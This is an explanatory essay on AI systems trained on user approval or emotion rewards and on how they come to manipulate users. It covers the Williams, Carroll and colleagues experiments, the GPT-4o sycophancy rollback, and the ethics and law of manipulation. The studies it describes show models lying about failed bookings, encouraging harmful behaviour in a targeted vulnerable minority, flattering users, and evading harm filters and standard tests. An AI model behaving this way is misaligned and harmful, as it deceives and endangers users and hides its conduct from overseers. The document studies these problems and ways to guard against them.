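For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval instead of emotion. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that already had safety training. The model talked with simulated users, who gave especially good conversations a thumbs-up and especially bad ones a thumbs-down. An algorithm then made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the cycle repeated with the updated model.

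They built four environments in which they expected trouble.

| Environment | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Supporting a harmful desire the user already has | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking-assistance | Not mentioning that the booking system had failed | To lie about the booking or discourage the trip |
| Action-advice | The user trying something harmful and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
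| Political-questions | Agreeing with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

The original model behaved well in almost all of these conversations, except some on action-advice. Harmful replies could at first arise only through random variation, but the model learned to produce them within a few rounds. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. So safety training did not stop these models from learning the harmful behaviour that the objective rewarded.

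These models had an easier strategy to discover than the office assistant did, though, because a conversation lasted one or two steps and a harmful reply was rewarded almost at once. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm than it did with shorter horizons. The experiments therefore don't show that a model would find a persuasion strategy that earns less reward for several hours before it earns more.

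The booking environment is the closest to a choice between changing the situation and changing the user. The booking software returned an error, so the model couldn't get the ticket, and users tended to disapprove if it admitted this. The model learned to lie, which changed only what the user believed and earned a thumbs-up before the user could get to the airport and discover the problem. It also learned to question the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather, since a user who no longer wants to travel has no reason to mind a failed booking. This is much like talking someone out of caring about a deadline, except that here the model had no honest way to fix the problem.

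Williams and colleagues concede that the users in action-advice were unrealistic, and none of their environments had real users. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because a model can learn from such feedback even if only a small minority of users give it.

### Finding the vulnerable 2 percent

To test this, they divided the therapy-talk users into one group that approved when the model encouraged harmful behaviour and another that did not. The model's background text suggested that people in the first group were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that those in the second made their own decisions. Even when the first group was only 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour among them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to tell the groups apart from cues other than gullibility.

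Suppose each user awards a point for the kind of reply they approve of and takes away a point for the other kind. If 2 percent approve of harmful replies, a model that gives everyone harmless replies averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 points. A model that identifies the 2 percent and gives harmful replies only to them averages 1 point. The difference is small, but the objective favours the second model because its score with the other 98 percent is no lower.

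Targeting also makes the harm hard to notice. The model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people and agreeing with them too readily). Even models trained entirely on exploitable users often showed no change. The tests consist of ordinary questions, so a model that behaves badly only with certain people will usually pass them.

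When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. The model had never been trained on written reasoning. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do, but note that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Either way, a company that checked the reasoning for openly bad intentions would have found few.

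### What safety training and filtering fixed

One proposed remedy was to keep ordinary safety examples in the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when such examples made up 75 percent of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was gone.

Williams and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which it judged the chatbot's behaviour harmful, whatever the user thought of it. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. In one version, the algorithm also used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

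In the booking environment, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings. The model then more often discouraged users from booking, which the filter was worse at detecting. This may have made things worse for the developer, because users eventually discover that they have no ticket but may never realise that a chatbot talked them out of a trip.

The results in therapy-talk and political-questions are stranger. The filter recognised harmful conversations well in both and removed a large share of them, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that remained. These cases train a model in the same direction as the worst ones, and if users reward each step towards encouragement, the model can go further than any single example it learned from.

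### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI normally combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. In an early assessment, it said the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks had probably increased the sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much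 attention to short-term feedback.

User approval also influenced the release decision. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. Automatic tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, mainly because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user test favoured a model that had learned to please users. Krueger and colleagues' simulated learners had the same kind of problem when selection favoured behaviour that the training reward was meant to discourage.

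OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. This is the clearest case of a deployed chatbot becoming more flattering after a change to reward user approval. It wasn't a controlled experiment, because the same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and OpenAI thought these changes might have contributed. The model could gain approval by saying what people already liked to hear, and OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that it had learned to change people so that they would approve more later.

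Approval and mood can also differ in this case. An angry user may give a thumbs-up to a reply that makes her angrier, so rewards based on a wristband's readings and rewards based on an approval button could favor opposite replies to the same message.

### Warmth and accuracy

The Tencent model lost little in mathematics and coding, where its scores changed by about a point. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) give a reason to look for losses in other areas. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the results. They did not reward the models for how users felt, so the experiment tests the effect of a warm manner by itself.

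Warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the original models, averaged over questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong 4 to 35 percent of the time, depending on the task. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. In one example, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model agrees.

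For comparison, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Errors rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so the training process itself probably didn't cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that lost 8.6 points on a knowledge test. Wang and colleagues used tests of this kind to check their model for damage, but they did not test whether it would still correct a sad user who was wrong.

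An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports that when the researchers simply instructed two models to be warm, accuracy fell in a similar way, though by less and not as consistently. A prompt like Tencent's, which asks for a warm conversation that improves a friend's mood, might therefore make a model somewhat less accurate even before any emotion reward applies.

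Warmth and accuracy don't have to conflict, since a good doctor can manage both. But human writing may contain many examples of people being kind by avoiding contradiction, and a model that learns kindness from them may also learn to avoid contradiction. An AI office assistant would face this risk when a tense user says that the client surely won't mind a late report, because agreeing would calm her at once, whether or not she was right.

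### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots flatter people and how this affects them. Across 11 models, the chatbots endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models still sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which newer models have since replaced, so current rates may differ.

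In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who got flattery became more convinced that they were right, by 62 and 43 percent in the first two experiments and 25 percent in the third. They were also less willing to apologise, improve matters or change their own behaviour, by 28 and 21 percent in the first two experiments and 10 percent in the third.

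The study compared flattering replies with replies that did not flatter, so part of the difference may come from honest replies changing people's minds. The outcomes were also only ratings and stated intentions, and a person who feels unwilling to apologise may still do so later. Even so, the pattern closely fits the worry about emotion rewards, since the chatbot makes the user feel better about the quarrel and less likely to end it.

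People rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The "dependence" in the title refers to this inclination, and the researchers did not observe people becoming dependent over time. A reward based on approval or return visits would favour flattery, and a company that removed the flattery might lose users to one that didn't.

Replies that took the user's side had much the same effect whether they were warm or neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how convinced people were that they were right or how willing they were to make amends. It also didn't matter whether people thought a human or an AI had written the reply. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Making a chatbot sound less friendly would therefore probably not solve the problem, and might even make its flattery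 more persuasive.

In 66 of the Tencent scenarios, the simulated user wanted to hear that they were not at fault. The emotion score rises when a reply satisfies that wish, and no part of the reward measures whether the user was actually to blame. About one in eight training conversations therefore rewarded the model for this kind of reassurance, which made Cheng and colleagues' participants less willing to repair a relationship.

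### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Telling people they are right is easier than changing what they believe. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

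Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The large effect is consistent with other research. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money. They attribute most of the advantage to how much information an AI can supply quickly. A remark slipped into a conversation about something else can convey little information.

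This is the best evidence against the idea that an office assistant could easily make its user less conscientious through months of small remarks. But a political issue may seldom come up in two months of ordinary chatbot use, whereas deadlines come up every day at work. The chatbot was also arguing against what people believed, while a tired user may like to hear that a deadline doesn't matter. And if she asks the assistant whether she should worry about the deadline, they are discussing it openly, and AI is far more persuasive in open discussion.

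An average can also hide a large effect on a vulnerable minority. A shift of 1 percentage point could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that 2 percent of people became 50 percentage points more likely to change their answer and the rest didn't change. The second possibility would be more useful to a system that learns to target individuals, as systems did in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

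Velez and colleagues built their chatbot to argue against each user's view. An assistant trained on wristband readings could instead learn from thousands of users which remarks work and on whom. Researchers have begun to give sensor readings to chatbots that try to persuade. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their views. After the first two, the experimenter told them that the headset would be passing their pulse and pupil size to the chatbot. With so few people, the study could detect only a large effect, and four conversations are too few to show whether changes in opinion build up over months.

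## Which changes to a user are acceptable

A chatbot that can sense its user's pulse could use the reading to win an argument with her or to help her through a panic attack. A rule against changing users would forbid both. People go to therapy, meditate and listen to music because they want to feel different, so the rule would stop software from giving help that they have asked for.

Suppose an assistant leads two people through a breathing exercise every evening, and each person's stress score falls from 70 to 45. One is a man whose wife died in the spring. The assistant can't remove the cause of his grief, but the exercise lets him sleep. The other is the office worker with too many deadlines. The exercise makes her workload bearable, so she never asks her manager to reduce it, and by winter she is ill. The assistant has helped him and harmed her, even though it used the same exercise and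 their scores fell by the same amount.

The reverse could also be true. The widower may see his grief as a form of loyalty and resent anything that dulls it. The office worker may only want to get through the last week before a long holiday. Judging either case requires knowing what the person wants and what the feeling would otherwise have led them to do.

### When the person before and the person after disagree

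It is hard to go by what a person wants when the change affects their wants. Carroll and colleagues give this problem an exact form. In their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, one can pick a single cognitive state θ, score the whole interaction by it, and ask which policy has the highest expected total. The setting is normatively ambiguous if

no policy π is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach.

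The case of someone who wants to lose a fear of flying may be unambiguous. They would choose treatment beforehand and be glad of it afterwards, so the same policy is best by both standards. The office worker's case is different. Suppose she would give two policies the following invented scores before and after the assistant has talked her out of caring about deadlines.

| Policy | Her score before the change | Her score after the change |
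|---|---|---|
| Get the deadline moved | 8 | 4 |
| Talk her out of caring | 2 | 9 |

If w is the weight given to her later judgement, moving the deadline scores 8 − 4w and persuasion scores 2 + 7w. Persuasion scores higher once w exceeds about 0.55. A designer can't work out what w should be from the table, or from any amount of further data on how she would score things.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story can reverse people's intuitions even when the mathematics stays the same. In their example, Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist but would be happy as one, and most people would side with Bob as he is now. If Bob instead hates exercise and wants the assistant to leave him alone, but would love exercise once he was fit, many people would side with the later Bob.

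Derek, the would-be poet, is a harder case because he holds to his ambition even though being a poet wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that acted on his present ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and then keep encouraging him to remain one, though as a poet he would score every step at −10. An assistant that acted on his feelings at each moment would leave the ambition unfulfilled.

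In the conspiracy theory example, we can dismiss the later Bob's opinion because of how he came to hold it. The opinion of Derek the poet is harder to dismiss, because he has found out what a poet's life is like and nobody has deceived him. But the earlier Derek hasn't made a mistake either, because he never expected poetry to make him happy. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can define the best behaviour in such cases. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

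### Consent beforehand

One option is to rely on the person's own judgement by asking them before changing anything. In *Wired Emotions*, Steinert and Friedrich (2019) discuss brain-computer interfaces that detect or alter emotions. They describe mental integrity as a person's control over their own mental states and brain data, which nobody may monitor or manipulate without consent. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) likewise think that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics.

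People often can't tell what they are agreeing to. Davis and Ruotsalo (2024), in *Physiological Data*, imagine a news site that uses readers' bodily signals to offer them a healthier mix of emotions. The same signals could reveal what readers privately think of each article, and people who signed up to improve their habits could become targets of covert marketing. Davis and Ruotsalo also describe "coerced utilization", in which social, economic or legal pressure gives people a strong incentive to adopt a technology. If an employer offers every employee a stress wristband, those who refuse may worry about how refusing looks.

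A designer could ask users to consent to a particular method and purpose, and let them withdraw that consent later. But withdrawal raises the original problem again. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse her any junk food, then later tells it to forget that and order some. If the assistant obeys, her first request did her no good, but if it refuses, it lets her past decision overrule what she wants now.

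Not all influence needs consent. In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, Farina gives the example of a friend who knows that you would like to run more but don't like running alone. One morning the friend texts to invite you on a run, and you go. The friend has changed your behaviour without asking permission to influence you, but few people would object. Consent seems to matter more as the influence gets stronger or harder to notice.

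### Endorsement afterwards

Another approach is to ask people later whether they are glad about the change. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest also asking them a question beforehand. A platform could ask how much time someone wants to spend on it next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of any change.

A user's approval after a change is weak evidence by itself that the change was acceptable, because whatever changed the user may also have produced the approval. Alice would endorse what her assistant had done once it had soothed her into eating badly, and an office worker would endorse what her own assistant had done once it had made her stop caring about deadlines. The office worker's approval would be stronger evidence if she still gave it after several weeks without the assistant and after reading a record of what it had said to her.

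Requiring approval before and after the change would protect Alice and the office worker, but it would also block some good changes. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially endorses his own unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that followed his initial preferences would encourage that thinking, even if he was going to question it later. A human therapist might avoid this problem by asking Charlie to agree to a goal, such as feeling less anxious, without asking him to approve each new thought in advance. That gives the therapist considerable discretion, and a company whose revenue depends on Charlie's continued use may not deserve as much discretion.

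### Openness

Many definitions of manipulation depend on whether the influence is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. If the person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion when the person assents to it and coercion when the person doesn't.

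*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) concludes that covertness is a useful proxy for manipulation but sometimes fails. The standard counterexample, which the paper discusses, is the guilt trip, where the manipulation is open. A chatbot might tell its user that it will be very lonely if she logs off. She can see exactly what it is doing, and she may stay anyway. Calling this coercion seems wrong, since she is free to leave.

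Designers also have to decide what to disclose. The office worker may know that the assistant earns reward when her score falls, but not that it has learned to mention easy-going clients at four in the afternoon. Farina thinks a person's autonomy is at risk if they don't know what software predicts from their emotions or why, even if they know it is reading them. A company could easily disclose the objective, but it may not know the tactics its system has learned. Asking users whether they noticed any influence doesn't solve this. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that the question can prompt them to say yes.

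An assistant that discloses its aim may still change its users a great deal. In the eight-week persuasion experiment, one openly persuasive conversation changed people's views far more than two months of covert argument. Disclosure is still valuable because it gives people a chance to refuse or argue back.

### The person's own reasoning

Whether a change is acceptable may depend on whether the influence works through the person's reasoning or bypasses it. Farina defines autonomy partly as the capacity to check one's motives against one's beliefs and desires, and argues that emotions are involved in this checking. On one theory, emotions make a person's values more noticeable, and on a stronger one, they are the person's moral judgements. On either theory, software that controls someone's emotions can affect what they decide.

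But music and breathing exercises don't work by giving people reasons, and neither do graphic warnings about smoking, from which smokers may learn nothing new. Conversely, one can manipulate people with accurate information. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes.

A better test may be whether the person can think as well after the influence as before it. Steinert and Friedrich discuss recalcitrant emotions, which conflict with a person's own judgement, such as a fear of tiny dogs in someone who knows they are harmless. Reducing that fear brings the person's feelings closer to their judgement. The office worker's stress fits her judgement that she has too much to do, so removing it takes away a reason to act. The widower's grief also fits his judgement, because his loss is real. But he can't reverse the loss,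 so easing his grief is less likely to make him overlook something he should do.

Even welcome help may weaken people's ability to manage their own feelings. Steinert and Friedrich imagine a flat whose lighting changes to calm its angry occupant, and ask how much the occupant has contributed to becoming calm. Fairclough (2023), in *Neuroadaptive Technology and the Self*, argues that delegating the management of feelings to a machine suppresses the human capacity to do it, and describes software that promotes "desirable" states as "paternalistic at best". This objection seems overstated for someone who chooses a calming playlist, and Steinert and Friedrich note that feedback from the brain can also help people gain control over their emotions. The objection is more convincing when the machine chooses the state, since Fairclough points out that the machine's choice will prevail if the user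 wants a different one.

### Harm

Steinert and Friedrich describe an interface that reminds people to take their medicine when it detects that they are in the right mood to do so. The same interface could detect when they are in the mood to buy something. Both uses take advantage of a passing mood, and the obvious difference is who benefits.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise and a standard for "better off". If the office worker's own standards change, the definition doesn't specify whether to use the old ones or the new ones. When the change is to political opinions, the choice of standard is itself politically disputed.

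Influence can be wrong even when it does no harm. Suppose a widower asks whether his wife suffered, and the assistant, which has access to the hospital's records, falsely tells him that she didn't. He sleeps better and never finds out. But he asked because he wanted the truth, and the assistant's lie took away his chance to decide what to do with it, though some people would call it kind to lie. Influence that hurts can also be acceptable, as when a good therapist leaves someone feeling worse for weeks. Harm is still hard to do without as a criterion, particularly for users who can't understand what they are agreeing to.

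### Incentive and intent

Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. This avoids arguments about what is good for people, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that it would count useful systems as manipulative. A program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it ignored that incentive. Manipulation doesn't require an incentive either, since there is a tiny chance that an untrained system would behave manipulatively.

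On one definition, a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as planning how the behaviour will affect an objective. This doesn't require consciousness, and calling the behaviour intentional doesn't excuse the system's designers. One possible test is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts. Suppose an assistant plays music to calm an office worker. If the music stops working and the assistant switches to reassuring remarks, it is probably pursuing her calm. If it goes on playing music, it may only have picked up a habit. A good nurse also pursues her patients' calm and would adapt in the same way, so the test can't show that the influence is wrong.

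Influence can be unacceptable even without intent. Farina, following the philosopher Michael Klenk, holds that people can manipulate through negligence, for instance by spreading misinformation without caring whether it is true. A company seems similarly negligent if it rewards its assistant for users' low stress scores and never checks how the assistant achieves them. The incentive criterion is most useful for deciding where to look for unacceptable influence, because training tends to strengthen whatever earns reward.

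The criteria give the same answer in some cases. If the assistant spends months quietly weakening the office worker's conscientiousness, the only thing in favour of the change is her later approval, which the assistant produced. None of the criteria gives a serious objection to the breathing exercise for the widower, who asks for it, knows what it is for and can stop at any time. The criteria conflict over Derek and Charlie, so a designer has to choose whose judgement to follow in their cases.

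### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Legislators have had to draw a line without settling these questions. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited certain practices since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, which do not obviously include bereavement.

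Whether the law prohibits a change therefore depends mainly on reasoning and harm. An assistant that gradually made the office worker indifferent to deadlines might fall outside the prohibition, because no single decision stands out and the harm may be hard to prove. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* also call for a narrow reading of the prohibitions, because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

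The prohibition applies even without an intention to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The words "or the effect" support this reading, although "purposefully" might suggest that someone at the company has to want to manipulate users. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes several ways to attribute intention to an AI system, such as looking at its designers' aims or its foreseeable effects. Looking at foreseeable effects resembles the legal idea of negligence.

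If a system has learned manipulative techniques because they earned reward, the prohibition can apply even though nobody intended it, provided the system meets the Act's conditions on distorted behaviour and significant harm. The incentive to manipulate is not illegal by itself, because a system that hasn't learned to act on it has no technique to prohibit. The incentive could still matter as evidence. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers are responsible for not releasing systems that are "reasonably likely to behave" in a prohibited way, and chatbot providers are expected to build in safeguards before release. In published experiments, models have learned to manipulate from approval clicks and similar feedback, so a company that trains on such clicks would find it hard to argue that manipulation was unforeseeable.

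The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the amendment removed none of the existing prohibitions and added two, on sexual or intimate images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, says the ban starts on 2 December. The new text is more explicit about unintended behaviour than the manipulation clause. It covers a system without adequate safeguards if its design or training makes the banned output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", even if this isn't the system's intended purpose. A similar test for manipulation would make it easier for regulators to act on a known incentive, but the new test applies only to the two new prohibitions.

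A separate rule, Article 5(1)(f), prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It applies whether or not the system changes anyone. The law firm Freshfields explains that the rule covers only inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, posture and typing patterns, and that physical states such as fatigue and pain don't count as emotions. The rule would cover software that inferred the office worker's stress from how she typed, but not from what she wrote. A pulse is probably biometric data too, so an employer who gave staff the wristband to keep them calm would probably break the law unless there was a real medical or safety reason.

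This rule does not cover recommenders trained on clicks or chatbots trained on approval unless they also infer emotions from biometric data. It also does not cover an assistant that reads the widower's pulse at home. The Commission classes permitted emotion recognition systems as high-risk, so their providers must manage risks and allow for human oversight, even if the customer uses the system only privately. The July amendment postponed these duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI*.

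## Objectives and designs that reduce the incentive

Regulators mostly act on what a system has already done to people. A company can act earlier by changing how its assistant is rewarded. It can change whose judgement sets the score, which effects of an action earn credit, or how wristband readings are used in training. All of these changes can weaken the incentive to change the user, but most require the company to know things about its users that a wristband doesn't measure.

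### Whose judgement sets the score

A wristband measures the user's current state, so an assistant rewarded for the readings is scored on a state it has helped to produce. Carroll and colleagues write R_θ for the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would assign to a step, and a designer can choose which θ to use. In their table of eight objectives, θ₀ is the user's state at the start, θ_t is her state at step t, and θ_H is her state at the end.

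| Objective | What the system maximises | Result for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of R_θt | Persuading her not to care pays, because the persuaded user scores every later step |
| Final reward | The sum of R_θH | Persuasion pays even more, because the persuaded user also scores the steps before she changed |
| Initial reward | The sum of R_θ0 | Making her easier to please earns nothing, but nor does respecting a change of mind |
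| Natural shifts reward | The sum of R_θ, averaged over the states she would probably have been in without the assistant | It allows for changes she would have gone through anyway, including bad ones |
| Constrained real-time reward | The sum of R_θt, using only policies that leave her states exactly as likely as they would be without the assistant | It rules out persuasion, along with much ordinary help |
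| Myopic reward | R_θt for the present step alone | Soothing earns the most, as it did over short horizons |
| Privileged reward | The sum of R_θ*, where θ* is a state the designer considers correct | The designer decides how much she should care about deadlines |
| ParetoUD | No single sum, but every θ must find the policy at least as good as doing nothing | It depends on how bad doing nothing would be |

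Final reward has some appeal because people often judge events better in hindsight. But a system can also influence how the user judges events afterward. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, a system trained on final reward shows him the theories even if it has only one step, because one step is enough to convert him and the converted Bob approves. Carroll and colleagues liken final reward to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished replies. A model can win those comparisons by flattering the judge, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

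Initial reward is close to Hibbard's 2012 proposal to score every future by a person's present values. It removes the gain from making the user easier to please, but it can't be measured with a wristband, because a reading taken in June reflects the user as they are in June. The company would need a model of how much June's events would have stressed the user as they were in January.

### Lock-in

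Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences can also keep those preferences from changing. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. A system trained on initial reward keeps showing him conspiracy theories and, if he loses interest, tries to revive it. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They borrow the term from discussions of advanced AI freezing the values of a whole society, and apply it to a system that keeps one person in a state they would otherwise have left.

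Their version of the video game Overcooked shows that this could happen even over something trivial. A player who likes only serving soup wanders into a far corner of the kitchen and could carry an onion back with almost no extra effort, which would help the team's score. But handling onions makes the player like onions and so spend less time serving. A robot trained on the player's initial preferences therefore blocks them from using the onion.

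An office worker might set up her assistant in the first week of a new job, when she wants to answer every message within the hour. A year later, she would like her evenings free. If the assistant's reward still depends on what she wanted in that first week, it loses reward whenever she ignores a message, so it has an incentive to keep her anxious about her inbox. Asking her every year what she wants may not help, because if the assistant has kept her anxious, she will probably give the same answers.

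Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid this by letting the standard change as the person would have changed without the system. But without the assistant, the office worker might have burned out. The assistant would then be serving the preferences she would have had when exhausted, even though its help prevented the burnout. Neither objective completely prevents influence, since both still reward talking Derek into becoming a poet, although he will hate the life once he has it.

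### Why caution often means doing nothing

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are the most cautious of the eight objectives. Carroll and colleagues list the best policies for five small examples. The default policy is best in all five under constrained real-time reward and in four under ParetoUD. One of those four involves a person who hates exercise but would love it once fit, so a fitness assistant built on either objective would leave that person inactive.

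The constraint is so restrictive because it requires the person's states to have exactly the same probabilities as they would without the system. Moving one deadline violates the constraint if θ includes how tense the office worker is, and moving deadlines for a year would probably violate it even if θ includes only her lasting dispositions.

ParetoUD permits influence as long as no version of the person objects. A policy π has to satisfy

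EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ the person could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as scored by θ. Carroll and colleagues call this unambiguous desirability, which gives the objective its last two letters. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the rest.

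The office worker in the earlier example scored moving the deadline at 8 before she stopped caring and 4 afterwards. She scored being talked out of caring at 2 before and 9 afterwards. The options ParetoUD allows depend on how she would score doing nothing.

| Doing nothing, scored before the change | Doing nothing, scored after it | What ParetoUD allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Moving the deadline or persuading her |
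| 3 | 3 | Moving the deadline |
| 3 | 5 | Doing nothing |

In the bottom row, the indifferent user thinks a fuss with the client is worse than a late report, so she vetoes the extension. Her veto counts even if the assistant never makes her indifferent, because the assistant could do so. A preference that only manipulation would produce can therefore block help that the actual user wants. In the top row, missing the deadline is so damaging that even her present self slightly prefers persuasion to inaction. ParetoUD then allows persuasion, though she would much rather have the extension.

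The one example in which ParetoUD leads the system to act is also uncomfortable. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one short of his goal. If the system makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, he drinks two. His original self is satisfied, but his anxious self scores the result at −5. ParetoUD still selects this policy because every version of him finds it at least as good as leaving him alone.

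Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD would often lead to inaction in practice, because doing nothing always passes the test. Carroll and colleagues agree that it may be too conservative, but suggest that if no action is good by every version of the user's standards, designers might ask whether to build the system at all. This seems too strict for a stress assistant, because a service the real user has paid for would be cancelled if a hypothetical version of that user were indifferent to it.

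### No credit for effects that run through dispositions

A designer can leave the scoring alone and change which effects of an action count. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* divides the world into an ordinary part and a delicate part. A state is delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily damage it. For the office assistant, the user's lasting dispositions are delicate and her calendar is ordinary.

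To score a possible action, the designer needs a default action, such as staying silent. The system estimates how the user's dispositions would develop after the default, and then calculates

score(a) = expected total reward if the assistant does a but her dispositions develop as they would after the default

The assistant picks the action with the highest score. Its calculation no longer includes an arrow from the action to the user's dispositions, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them.

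The new rule works on the earlier example, in which a deadline passes at hour 20 of 40 and the assistant earned 272 points for fixing the problem and 344 for persuasion. The assistant now has to score persuasion as though the user still cared. It would get 5 points an hour during the four hours of talk, then 3 points an hour until the deadline passes, because her stress would go back to 7. It would get nothing for the next ten hours and 3 points an hour for the last ten. Persuasion would therefore earn 98 points, less than the 272 for fixing the problem, so the assistant should get the deadline moved.

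The rule does not prevent the other shortcuts. Music affects how she feels in the moment without changing her dispositions, so over a few hours soothing her still earns more reward than an extension does. Loosening the strap, which changes only the reading, also remains possible. The designers would need a separate remedy for each.

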